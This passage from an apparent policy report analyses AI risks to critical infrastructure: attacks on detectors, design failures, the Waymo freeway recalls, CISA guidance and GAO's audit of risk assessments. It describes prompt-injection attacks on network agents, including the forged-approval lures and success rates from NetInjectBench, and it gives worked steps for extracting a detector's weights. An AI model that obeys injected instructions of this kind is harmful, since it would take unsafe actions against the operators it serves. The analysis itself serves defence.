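An attacker can also stop a model from giving useful answers, for instance by flooding it with requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists a subtler method, the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker chooses inputs that make the model use as much time or power as possible. The attacker only needs to be able to send inputs and does not change the model. The operator gets late answers or none, as they would after a physical attack on the data center that hosts the model.

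The danger depends on what the operator's screen shows when the water utility's detector stops working. If the screen still shows no alarm, the operator cannot tell whether the detector has failed or has found nothing wrong.

Attackers can also take a detector out of service by making people stop trusting it. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an early policy study, describes attackers causing so many false alarms that operators shut the system down. In the invented detector, a flow deviation of 2.6 sets off the alarm even when the pressure is normal. An intruder who faked that deviation every night could probably get a small utility to switch the detector off within a few weeks, and could then do damage unobserved.

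### Model inversion and extraction

Extraction means copying a model by querying it. The invented detector is easy to copy. When flow is normal, the alarm starts at a pressure deviation of about 1.67, and when pressure is normal, it starts at a flow deviation of 2.5. Dividing the threshold of 1.0 by these two numbers gives the weights, 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker who knows that each deviation lies between 0 and 5 can find it to within about 0.01 in nine tries by halving the range each time.

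Real models have far more to copy, but an attacker may not need a full copy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier that the attacker knows nothing about beforehand.

Extraction does not change the model, and the operator sees only the queries. On a live detector, however, some attempts would set off the alarm. A careful attacker would prefer to buy the same product and practice on it in private, although this works less well if each plant trains the product on its own data.

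Inversion means working back from a model's answers to the data it learned from. The harm is most obvious when the data are personal. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a leak can expose patients' records. In an industrial plant, inversion might reveal how the equipment normally runs, which is part of what an intruder needs to know to cause physical damage.

### Prompt injection

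Language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and data as text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes instructions that the model treats as legitimate. The attacker can type them in directly or hide them in a web page, email or log file that the model will read while working for someone else. The second method, called indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the model. Neither method changes the model's parameters. The resulting action may look reasonable to the operator, and the stated reason for it may be a forged approval.

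*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents for running computer networks. The agents read trouble tickets, alerts and logs, then choose a tool, such as one that fetches more logs or changes a device's configuration. The team wrote 80 attack scenarios and ran each with three small language models, for 240 attempts. Half the scenarios contained blunt orders to ignore policy, and the other half more plausible lies, such as a claim that a manager had already approved the change.

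| Defense | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Warnings or reminders in the prompt, or marking of untrusted text | 18–26% |
| A second model call that reviews the proposed action | 10% |
| A ban on all configuration changes | 5% |
| A check against approval records outside the model | 0% |

The ban also blocked every legitimate change, while the check against approval records allowed them all. That check works only if the attacker cannot alter the records. Each scenario involved a single decision, so the results do not cover an agent that reads a malicious log halfway through a long job.

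Prompt injections found on the web are much less effective than the ones Shayoni and colleagues wrote. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 12,000 injections. They found another 3,300 through two services that scan the internet. Many came from site owners who wanted to detect AI crawlers or keep them from using the content. The team then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing injections. Models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Shayoni and colleagues wrote their attacks for a particular job and tested them only on small models, which probably explains much of the difference.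 An attacker who has studied a particular utility would write injections more like theirs than like those on the average web page.

The 2024 DHS list does not name prompt injection, at least in Hogan Lovells' summary. The category still covers it, since CISA's definition includes manipulating an AI system into acting harmfully. The list probably omits it because the sectors were mostly using predictive AI in January 2024. But researchers had described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and DHS expected generative AI to spread. An operator who used the list as a checklist would miss the attack most relevant to a new AI assistant.

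### Other gaps in the list

NIST published its taxonomy in March 2025, 11 months after the DHS guidelines. It separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI and sorts them by the attacker's goal. Most of its classes have a close match on the DHS list:

| Attack class in NIST's taxonomy | Closest item on the DHS list |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning and model poisoning | Manipulation of algorithms or data |
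| Evasion | Evasion |
| Energy-latency attacks | Interruption of service |
| Reconstruction of training data | Model inversion |
| Model extraction | Model extraction |
| Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data | Model inversion, loosely |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | None |
| Compromising resources connected to the model | None |

The DHS list describes attacks on a model that produces a forecast or an alarm, and it fits an agent with access to other systems less well. For example, a language model connected to a maintenance database and a work-order system gives an attacker a route into both, and the damage then depends more on what the model is permitted to do than on the model itself.

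NIST also has a class for misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions a developer has built into a model. In the DHS scheme, this is usually a step toward an attack using AI, because the person wants the model's help attacking a different target.

Poisoning can also happen at a supplier, before the operator receives the model. NIST treats this as an attack, but DHS lists supply-chain vulnerabilities under failures in design and implementation, which do not require an attacker. DHS's category of attacks on AI systems is broader than NIST's taxonomy in that it also covers ordinary break-ins to the computers that run an AI system, such as an intruder changing a detector's threshold. NIST leaves these break-ins to other cybersecurity taxonomies.

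### Evidence from working systems

None of these experiments took place at a working utility. SWaT is a real plant, but it produces five gallons of water a minute, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025). Hoque and colleagues simulated their grid, and the agents in *NetInjectBench* chose actions in written scenarios.

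Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion attacks by real criminals in other fields. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that state agencies used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best alteration. Real attackers seem to use the simplest trick that works, so the sophisticated methods in research papers may be a poor guide to what a utility will face first.

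The evidence for water plants concerns conventional attacks. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) includes a survey of real incidents in which attackers disrupted operations but people intervened manually before the water became contaminated. An attacker who can get in with a stolen password has little reason to fool an AI system, and perhaps few plants yet depend on one for anything critical. Some attacks may also have gone unrecorded, since a successful evasion triggers no alarm.

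Laboratory experiments can overstate the threat to detectors because the attackers often know more about the detector than a real intruder would. Experiments also tend to overstate how well detectors perform. Using recordings from a different grid testbed, Hoque and colleagues found that a detector scored 0.96 when they shuffled the data before splitting them into training and test sets. With no one attacking it, the detector scored 0.80 when they trained it on the earlier data and tested it on the later data, as a real operator would have to.

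### Defenses and their limits

The most direct defense against evasion is adversarial training, which means adding correctly labeled examples of evasion attacks to the training data. In the simulated grid with unmetered lines, it raised the share of attacks the detector caught from 26% to 53%. It also slightly lowered the detector's F1 score on readings that no one had tried to disguise, from 0.89 to 0.84.

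Mustafa and colleagues report a better result from SWaT, where detectors trained on 112,480 adversarial examples reached 95% accuracy. But only about 12% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 88% accurate. The team also made its training examples by altering records from the same set of attacks.

Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer, so that a small alteration is less likely to change the result. On the recordings from the second testbed, it raised the detector's score under attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but it also produced false alarms in 9.1% of normal time windows. Each window lasted half a second, so an operator would get a false alarm about every five or six seconds.

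Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defenses against evasion often fail once someone designs an attack to beat them. Researchers defeated 10 methods of detecting altered inputs in one study and 13 defenses in another. The AI algorithms in common use have no general mathematical proof of security, unlike much of modern cryptography.

Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on real traffic from electrical substations, using only the part of each message that identifies the sender, the recipient and the type of data. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of attacks that changed a reported value, because the data it received did not include the values. No model could reliably recover the values from that data, so improving detection of these attacks would require more data.

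Physical measurements fill part of this gap, but an attacker who acts slowly can still avoid detection. On a larger simulated grid, the team introduced a false shift very slowly. A test for sudden changes caught 14% of these attacks, and a test that compared the grid with its normal range of states caught 48%.

Defending against poisoning requires protecting the data. On May 22, 2025, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, and CISA encouraged owners of critical infrastructure to review it. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) summarizes the guidance, which addresses three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which changing conditions make a model less accurate without any attacker. The agencies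 recommend that organizations record where data came from, use digital signatures and other checks to reveal changes, limit and log access, and look for suspicious patterns before training.

These measures would stop an intruder from quietly editing the water utility's archive. But a signature proves only that no one has changed the data since it was signed. If the intruder disturbs the pump, the sensors record the odd readings accurately and the utility signs them. A search for outliers might not help either, since scores of 1.0 are within the range that the detector already accepts. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) similarly finds that existing security practices can reduce many of the risks to AI data but do not fit some of them well.

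The guidance also warns about huge datasets collected from the web, and about attackers who plant material just before someone collects it. An attacker who knew where the collector would look could easily plant Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents this way. A utility that buys a finished language model cannot search the training data for such documents, so it has to rely on the supplier's checks.

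## Failures in AI design and implementation

The third DHS category covers harm from AI systems that nobody attacked. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists brittleness, statistical bias, over-reliance and under-reliance on AI, inconsistent maintenance, and supply-chain vulnerabilities. It calls the category "inaccuracies" instead of "failures". "Inaccuracies" is too narrow, because an AI system can be as accurate as its supplier promised and still lead people to damage equipment.

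A wrong output from an AI model causes a physical disruption only if a person or a machine acts on it. An operator, a control program or a safety device is usually in place between the model and the equipment and could still prevent the harm.

### Brittleness

A brittle model works well on inputs like those it learned from and fails on unfamiliar ones. The grid operator whose forecast failed in a hard freeze had such a model. Suppose the coldest day in its training data was 30°F, when demand was 20,000 megawatts, and that demand had risen by 100 megawatts for each degree the temperature fell. The model extends that trend to 0°F and forecasts 23,000 megawatts. But below 20°F, many heat pumps can't supply enough heat and switch to electric resistance heating, so demand rises by 250 megawatts per degree and reaches 26,000 megawatts at 0°F.

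The operator has scheduled generators for the forecast plus a reserve of 2,000 megawatts, so it is 1,000 megawatts short. If it cannot buy that much from its neighbors, it has to cut off some customers during a freeze to keep the rest of the grid running.

The forecast looks as precise as on any other day. Checking the input would have caught the problem, since software can easily compare the temperature with the range in the training data and warn that 0°F is 30 degrees below it. The operator could then schedule more reserve or ask a dispatcher who remembers the last hard winter. The check works less well when every input is within its usual range and only the combination is new.

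### Statistical bias

A biased model errs consistently in one direction or for one group, often because its training data covered that group poorly. Unlike a brittle model, it can be wrong even under ordinary conditions.

A water utility might train a model to find leaks using data mostly from newer districts, which have more sensors. Suppose the model finds 95% of leaks there but only 50% in the old town. If the old town accounts for 10% of the leaks in the test data, the model finds 90.5% of them overall, and the utility may see no reason to look further.

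The utility sends repair crews where the model reports leaks. In the old town, half the leaks keep growing until a main bursts, which floods a street and leaves the fire hydrants without pressure. The next version of the model then learns from the crews' repair records, which undercount the old town's leaks. Scoring the model separately for each district would reveal the problem, and inspecting some pipes at random would provide the missing data. Gaps like this are probably common. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that good sensor data can be hard to collect from equipment spread over many sites.

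### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Operators can trust an AI system too much or too little, and the same system can lead to both. Suppose a detector on a plant's pumps catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. One reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault. A million readings then divide as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
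| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 102. In general, if *b* is the share of readings that come from faults, *s* the share of faults the detector catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When faults are this rare, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Even if a detector caught every fault, only about one in 101 of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

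At one reading a minute, the operators get 14 or 15 alarms a day and about one real fault a week. After a month of walking out to healthy pumps, they will probably start silencing alarms without checking. If they investigate one alarm in ten, chosen at random, they find about 10% of the faults, although the detector catches 99%. This under-reliance is understandable, but eventually a pump that the detector correctly flagged will seize up.

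The plant's managers might respond by having the alarm shut down pumps automatically. This would catch nearly every fault the detector can find, but it would also stop healthy pumps about 100 times for each faulty one. Such over-reliance could interrupt the water supply more often than the faults would have.

Automatic shutdown can still be the right choice. Stopping a pump on every alarm saves money when an untreated fault costs more than about 102 times as much as a stop. If a stop costs $2,000, the fault would have to cost more than about $204,000. A fault in a small pump with a spare beside it would cost far less than that, but a fault that could release a toxic gas might cost that much.

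Operators can also rely too much on the absence of an alarm. When this detector raises no alarm, the chance of a fault is only about one in 990,000, so operators have good reason to relax. But the detector still misses a fault roughly every two years, and by then staff may have stopped making rounds. CISA warns that staff who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

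A second source of evidence helps with false alarms. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against what they can see and hear. If the plant added an equally accurate detector with independent errors, and acted only when both signaled a fault, about half of the alarms it acted on would be real. It would still catch 98% of faults. However, real detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag a pump that is starting up after a repair.

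### Maintenance and supply chains

A model that works well at first can fail later because the plant changes. Suppose a utility uses an AI model to detect pump faults from the current the motor draws, then replaces a worn pump with one that draws more. The detector was trained on the old pump, so it classifies the new one's normal current as a fault and sounds the alarm all day. A technician raises the alarm threshold and plans to have the detector retrained, but changes jobs before that happens. A year later, a failing bearing raises the current, but not past the new threshold, so no alarm sounds and the motor burns out.

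The code had no errors, and raising the threshold for a week was reasonable. The utility could have prevented the failure with a maintenance procedure that requires a review of the detector whenever someone replaces equipment it monitors. To make such reviews possible, CISA asks operators to inventory AI components and everything that relies on them, log the components' inputs and outputs, and define safe behavior.

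An updated AI model can fail on cases that the old version handled. A plant that keeps the old version can at least go back to it.

An operator may not control updates to AI that comes from a supplier. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a utility may acquire an AI system just by replacing a controller. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work, and if the supplier's cloud service fails, the plant can lose a function it needs. If 50 utilities use the same product, a bad update can affect all of them on the same night, leaving none with staff to lend to the others. A control panel that works without the supplier, and people who know how to use it, would limit the damage at each site.

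CISA advises operators to demand contracts that describe any AI features and let operators switch them off. Suppliers should also tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A large power company can probably get such terms, but a town with three water department employees will more likely sign the standard contract.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

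In the transportation sector, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona starting in early April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June as a result, according to a letter from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026).

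According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cars either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave the wrong priority to other hazards. Failing to recognize a zone is ordinary brittleness, but wrong priorities are closer to a design flaw, since a car could detect the closure and still drive into it.

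Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May. It began updating its software on June 16, according to a copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and gradually brought the rides back from late July. Its cars entered a freeway construction zone again on November 5, when three drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

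California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from November 11. A spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where construction crews were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Later in November it issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for a problem with closed freeway lanes, and the other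 was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

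These figures are compatible with the state's decision, because a car can be much safer than a person on average and much worse in one rare situation. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small part of the 270 million miles, and closed freeway lanes for almost none of them. Results also varied by city in the institute's study. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

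Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that another reason for caution is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect how the current cars drive. By the same reasoning, a successful fix could soon make the November incidents a poor guide to Waymo's safety.

Two earlier recalls also involved situations where ordinary driving habits are wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had finished signaling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Fixing such cases one at a time works only if there are few unusual situations, and so far new ones keep appearing.

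Cars that share software can repeat one mistake in many places, as the three cars near Burlingame may have done. But a company can also withdraw a whole fleet from the freeways at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. That fallback worked here, in that the cars went back to surface streets and nobody was hurt, but it took seven months from the first incidents, and a regulator had to force the second withdrawal. Waymo's remote staff, who can help its cars when they have trouble, did not keep them out of the closures.

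### The joint principles for operational technology

On December 3, 2025, CISA published principles for sites such as water treatment plants, which have to keep operating when something goes wrong, whereas a robotaxi can usually pull over. CISA wrote them with Australia's cybersecurity center, in collaboration with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles are voluntary and focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

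The four principles ask operators to understand AI and its risks, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a way to fall back. In practice, an operator that followed them would:

- **Consider the alternatives.** An established technology may already do the job with less complexity.
- **Test away from the plant.** The AI system should run on test equipment first and reach live equipment only after it has done well there.
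- **Send data out.** The plant's network should push data to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent connection into the plant.
- **Keep a person involved.** AI should have limited active control of equipment unless a human can intervene.
- **Prepare to do without it.** The operator should set a level of performance below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass the AI system.

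CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because they can make up plausible but false information. It says predictive models are typically used near the equipment and language models in the business network. A language model that drafts work orders can still cause harm if a technician follows a false instruction, but the technician has a chance to notice the error.

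The principles are weaker on numbers. They recommend that operators compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults, as in the pump example, but suggest no acceptable ratio. They include a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its goals are precise, such as a 25% cut in downtime, but its only requirement for erroneous alarms is that they be "rare". The one risk it names is that the operator might replace equipment too early. It does not mention that the system could miss a fault and the generator could fail in service. An operator who copied this assessment could easily buy the pump detector and consider its 99% figure good enough.

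AI can also undermine the conditions that human oversight depends on. CISA acknowledges that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators who have dismissed many false alarms may miss a real one, and they may struggle to take manual control if they haven't used it for years. The principles recommend training to maintain these skills. Regular drills with the AI switched off would show whether the training had worked.

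Existing standards do not fill these gaps. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems and the tools for explaining their decisions may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial sites. A utility that wants to follow the principles therefore has to set many of its own limits.

### One category for different mistakes

The pump detector's failure would involve at least three mistakes. The developer shipped a product with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the utility's buyer looked only at the share of faults it caught, and the operators eventually stopped checking the alarms. Correcting these mistakes would take a better model, a better purchasing process and a more manageable workload, each of which would be a different person's responsibility.

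This is a good argument for splitting the category. If DHS learned that a sector had suffered ten failures in design and implementation, it would not know whether to press suppliers for better software or help utilities hire more staff. The failures in this category all happen without an attacker, but they may have little else in common. A coding error might affect every customer of a product, while an inattentive operator usually affects one site.

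The pump failure required all three mistakes. With a lower false-alarm rate, the operators would have kept checking, and a careful buyer would have rejected the product or budgeted for more staff. An investigator who had to choose between "software defect", "procurement" and "human error" would leave out most of the explanation. The choice would also lead to a dispute in which the supplier blamed the operators and the utility blamed the software. A broad category makes it harder for either to treat the failure as the other's problem. Similarly, Industrial Cyber reports that under DHS's guidelines, operators who did not design an AI system may still bear some responsibility for deploying, managing, maintaining or retiring it.

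The cause of a failure may also be unclear for months. Waymo's June recall did not establish whether its cars had failed to recognize construction zones or had recognized them but prioritized something else. An early report that uses a broad category can be correct when a more specific category would be a guess. A plant that can run safely by hand has some protection whichever mistake caused the failure.

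DHS could keep the broad category and also ask at which stages someone could have prevented the failure. CISA's definition already distinguishes planning, building, deploying and running an AI system. The pump failure would count under several of these, and over time the reports would show whether a sector's failures came mainly from its suppliers or from its own practices. The reports would still miss failures that had not yet caused damage, such as a control room where everyone ignores the alarm but no pump has broken.

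## How the categories become a level of risk

Sorting AI risks into the three DHS categories tells a utility the source of each risk but not its size. To decide which risks to spend money on first, the utility also needs the level of each risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with its impact, or how much harm it would do.

### Likelihood and impact

The simplest way to combine impact and likelihood is to multiply them. Suppose a water utility scores impact from 1 to 10 and considers two events that could happen in the coming year. In the first, an attacker uses AI to break in and shut down the main treatment plant. The utility gives this an impact of 9 and a likelihood of 1%. In the second, a faulty AI detector stops healthy pumps and leaves part of the town without water for a day. The utility gives this an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 30%.

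Attack: 9 × 0.01 = 0.09

Faulty detector: 4 × 0.30 = 1.2

When likelihood is counted as well as impact, the faulty detector is more than 13 times as large a risk as the attack. A utility that ranked the two by impact alone would deal with the attack first.

The 1% is probably the shakiest of these numbers. If the utility knows only that the attack's likelihood is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, the result could go either way:

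| Likelihood of the attack | Level of risk | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009 | Faulty detector |
| 1% | 0.09 | Faulty detector |
| 5% | 0.45 | Faulty detector |
| 13.3% | 1.2 | Equal |
| 20% | 1.8 | Attack |

The order flips at 1.2 / 9, or about 13.3%.

Which risk is larger also depends on what the impact scores mean. If a 4 stands for $1 million in damage and a 9 for $1 billion, the attack has an expected cost of $10 million and the faulty detector $300,000. The attack is then the larger risk at any likelihood above 0.03%. Scores from 1 to 10 rank events by impact, but multiplying them by likelihood makes sense only if a 9 is two and a quarter times as bad as a 4.

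DiMolfetta (June 2026) reported in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* that federal agencies would have to plan first against the most devastating attacks. If "most devastating" refers only to potential harm, this ranks attacks by impact and would put the attack on the treatment plant first, even at a likelihood of 0.1%. That order would be right using the dollar figures above but wrong using the scores.

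### GAO's audit of the sector assessments

Between February and December 2024, GAO checked whether the 17 sector assessments from nine agencies contained what was needed to calculate a level of risk. It took six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk, confirmed the list with experts that included DHS, and rated each assessment on all six.

| Activity | Fully addressed | The rest |
|---|---|---|
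| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identifying safeguards | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Mapping safeguards to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies did well at listing items such as uses of AI and possible safeguards, but badly at measuring or connecting them. To identify a risk fully, an assessment had to cover the threat, the vulnerability it could exploit, the likelihood and the impact. No assessment fully covered all four. Only one gave likelihoods, and it must have fallen short on another factor.

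GAO's own definitions of likelihood could have caused some confusion. One is the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", and another is the probability that an event occurs. These can be very different numbers. A foreign intelligence service might have an 80% chance of being able to open a valve and a 1% chance of doing so this year. If one agency reported the first number and another the second, comparing their sectors would be meaningless.

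The safeguards were reasonable, and included testing AI systems, keeping backup systems, tracking the sources of data and installing a switch to turn off a compromised system. But one assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming any. Another listed safeguards against attacks using AI without specifying which attack each would stop. Such a list can hide a gap, because a switch that turns off the utility's own AI would not stop a fraudulent email.

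GAO thinks the agencies failed at this partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. That explains only part of the failure, because an agency can say that a second login step protects against stolen passwords without knowing how often anyone steals one. It needs the level of risk later, to decide which safeguards to fund first.

Because only one sector provided likelihoods, CISA could learn from the assessments what kinds of risk the sectors saw, but it had no sound way to determine which kind was largest.

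### Why the likelihoods were missing

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, a shortage of data and incomplete guidance. The deadline was tight, but agencies still listed more than 150 uses of AI. The shortage of data was a more serious obstacle. Dave Hinchman, a GAO director, said in a podcast quoted by MeriTalk that agencies had little history of AI risks to infrastructure and were "just starting to keep those records". CISA officials told GAO that the shortage might continue because AI and its uses keep changing.

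Gaps in the guidance best explain where the assessments were weak. According to GAO, the 2023 guidance and template did not cover the likelihood of a risk, the level of risk or the mapping of safeguards to risks, and the assessments were weakest in these three areas. Agencies mostly filled in the template they had. Better guidance would not have produced good data, but it would have led agencies to write down rough estimates and say how uncertain they were. One sector gave likelihoods without being prompted, although GAO did not say how sound they were.

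CISA's revised template of August 2024 fixed part of this. It had agencies describe specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, match safeguards to particular uses of AI, and express some aspects of risk as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. In November 2024 DHS published a framework on who is responsible for what when infrastructure uses AI, which CISA officials said dealt with impact but not likelihood. An agency that relied on these documents could easily have ranked risks by impact alone.

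### A recommendation still open

In December 2024, GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the guidance and template and share them with every sector agency. Sharing them mattered because CISA had planned a November workshop for the sectors it leads but had not said whether the other agencies would get the improvements. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025, too late for the second round of assessments, which agencies owed in January.

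The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), signed 13 days before DHS's first deadline for fixing the AI guidance, started a review of infrastructure policy, including the memorandum that assigns the sector agencies their roles. DHS told GAO that the review had paused work on the memorandum. DHS expected final government-wide guidance in June 2026 and said agencies would need more time after that. As of February 2026, its new target for fixing the AI guidance was March 31, 2027, two years after the first. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

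It is unclear what the new guidance would be for, since President Trump has revoked the order that required the assessments. However, a law from January 2021 still makes the sector agencies responsible for assessing risks to their sectors in general, and they can include AI.

Executive Order 14239 also called for a National Risk Register that would quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and guide public and private investment. The register would be close to what GAO wanted, and would cover every kind of hazard. It was due within 240 days, by November 13, 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the policy documents the order called for were not yet available. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, still described the register as something to implement. It also includes a commitment to revise the requirements for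 risk assessments, and it mentions AI only as a technology to build and adopt.

If officials read the order literally, the register could leave out the whole category of failures in AI design and implementation, except when a storm or an attacker triggers the failure. If a pump detector fails because someone replaced a motor, for example, the failure is neither natural nor malign.

Later news gives no sign that DHS will finish early. In July, Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that the department had proposed a replacement for the partnership framework it scrapped in 2025. CISA's strategic plan, published in October, emphasizes supply chains and mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

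### Attackers who respond to defenses

GAO's demand for likelihoods assumes that agencies could estimate them. Risk analysts have argued about this for years in connection with terrorism, where DHS has often used a formula with three factors:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Threat and vulnerability together make up the likelihood.

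*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula can mislead people who use it to allocate money. One objection is that the factors are often correlated. Suppose a plant's remote connection is open half the time. When it is open, there is a 40% chance that attackers try to get in, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success. When it is closed, nobody tries, and an attempt would have a 10% chance of success. An analyst who scores each factor separately gets an average threat of 20% and an average vulnerability of 30%, which multiply to 6%. The true probability of a successful attack is 10%, because attackers try only when the plant is more vulnerable.

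Cox also objected that a risk score doesn't show where spending would reduce risk the most. Suppose $100,000 would cut the faulty detector's risk of 1.2 by a tenth, while $1,000 would remove the attack's risk of 0.09 entirely. Spending on the attack would then reduce risk 75 times as much per dollar. GAO's sixth activity, mapping safeguards to risks, would supply some of the information for this comparison, but not the costs.

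His deeper objection is that an intelligent attacker's probability of attacking, unlike the probability of an earthquake, can change in response to the risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, gave the example of an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He skips the two that the defender thinks most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, and the two least likely, because they may not work. He chooses the one in the middle, so the attacks at the top of the ranking never happen. Another attacker might pick whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one.

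Brown and Cox showed with a second example that keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender might prepare heavily for B alone.

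But the attacker may be able to investigate before choosing. If he learns that B would fail, he switches to A, which the defender has left open. Their figures give these expected deaths, assuming that an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
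| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of an attack by plan A is 0%, 40% or 30% in the three rows, and the defender cannot tell from its own information which is right. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means preparing lightly for both plans, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, while concentrating on plan B could lead to 342,000.

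AI makes the lower rows of the table more realistic because attackers need less time and effort for research, as happened with the intruder at the Monterrey water utility. When an attacker can quickly check many possible ways in, a single strong defense protects less than it used to.

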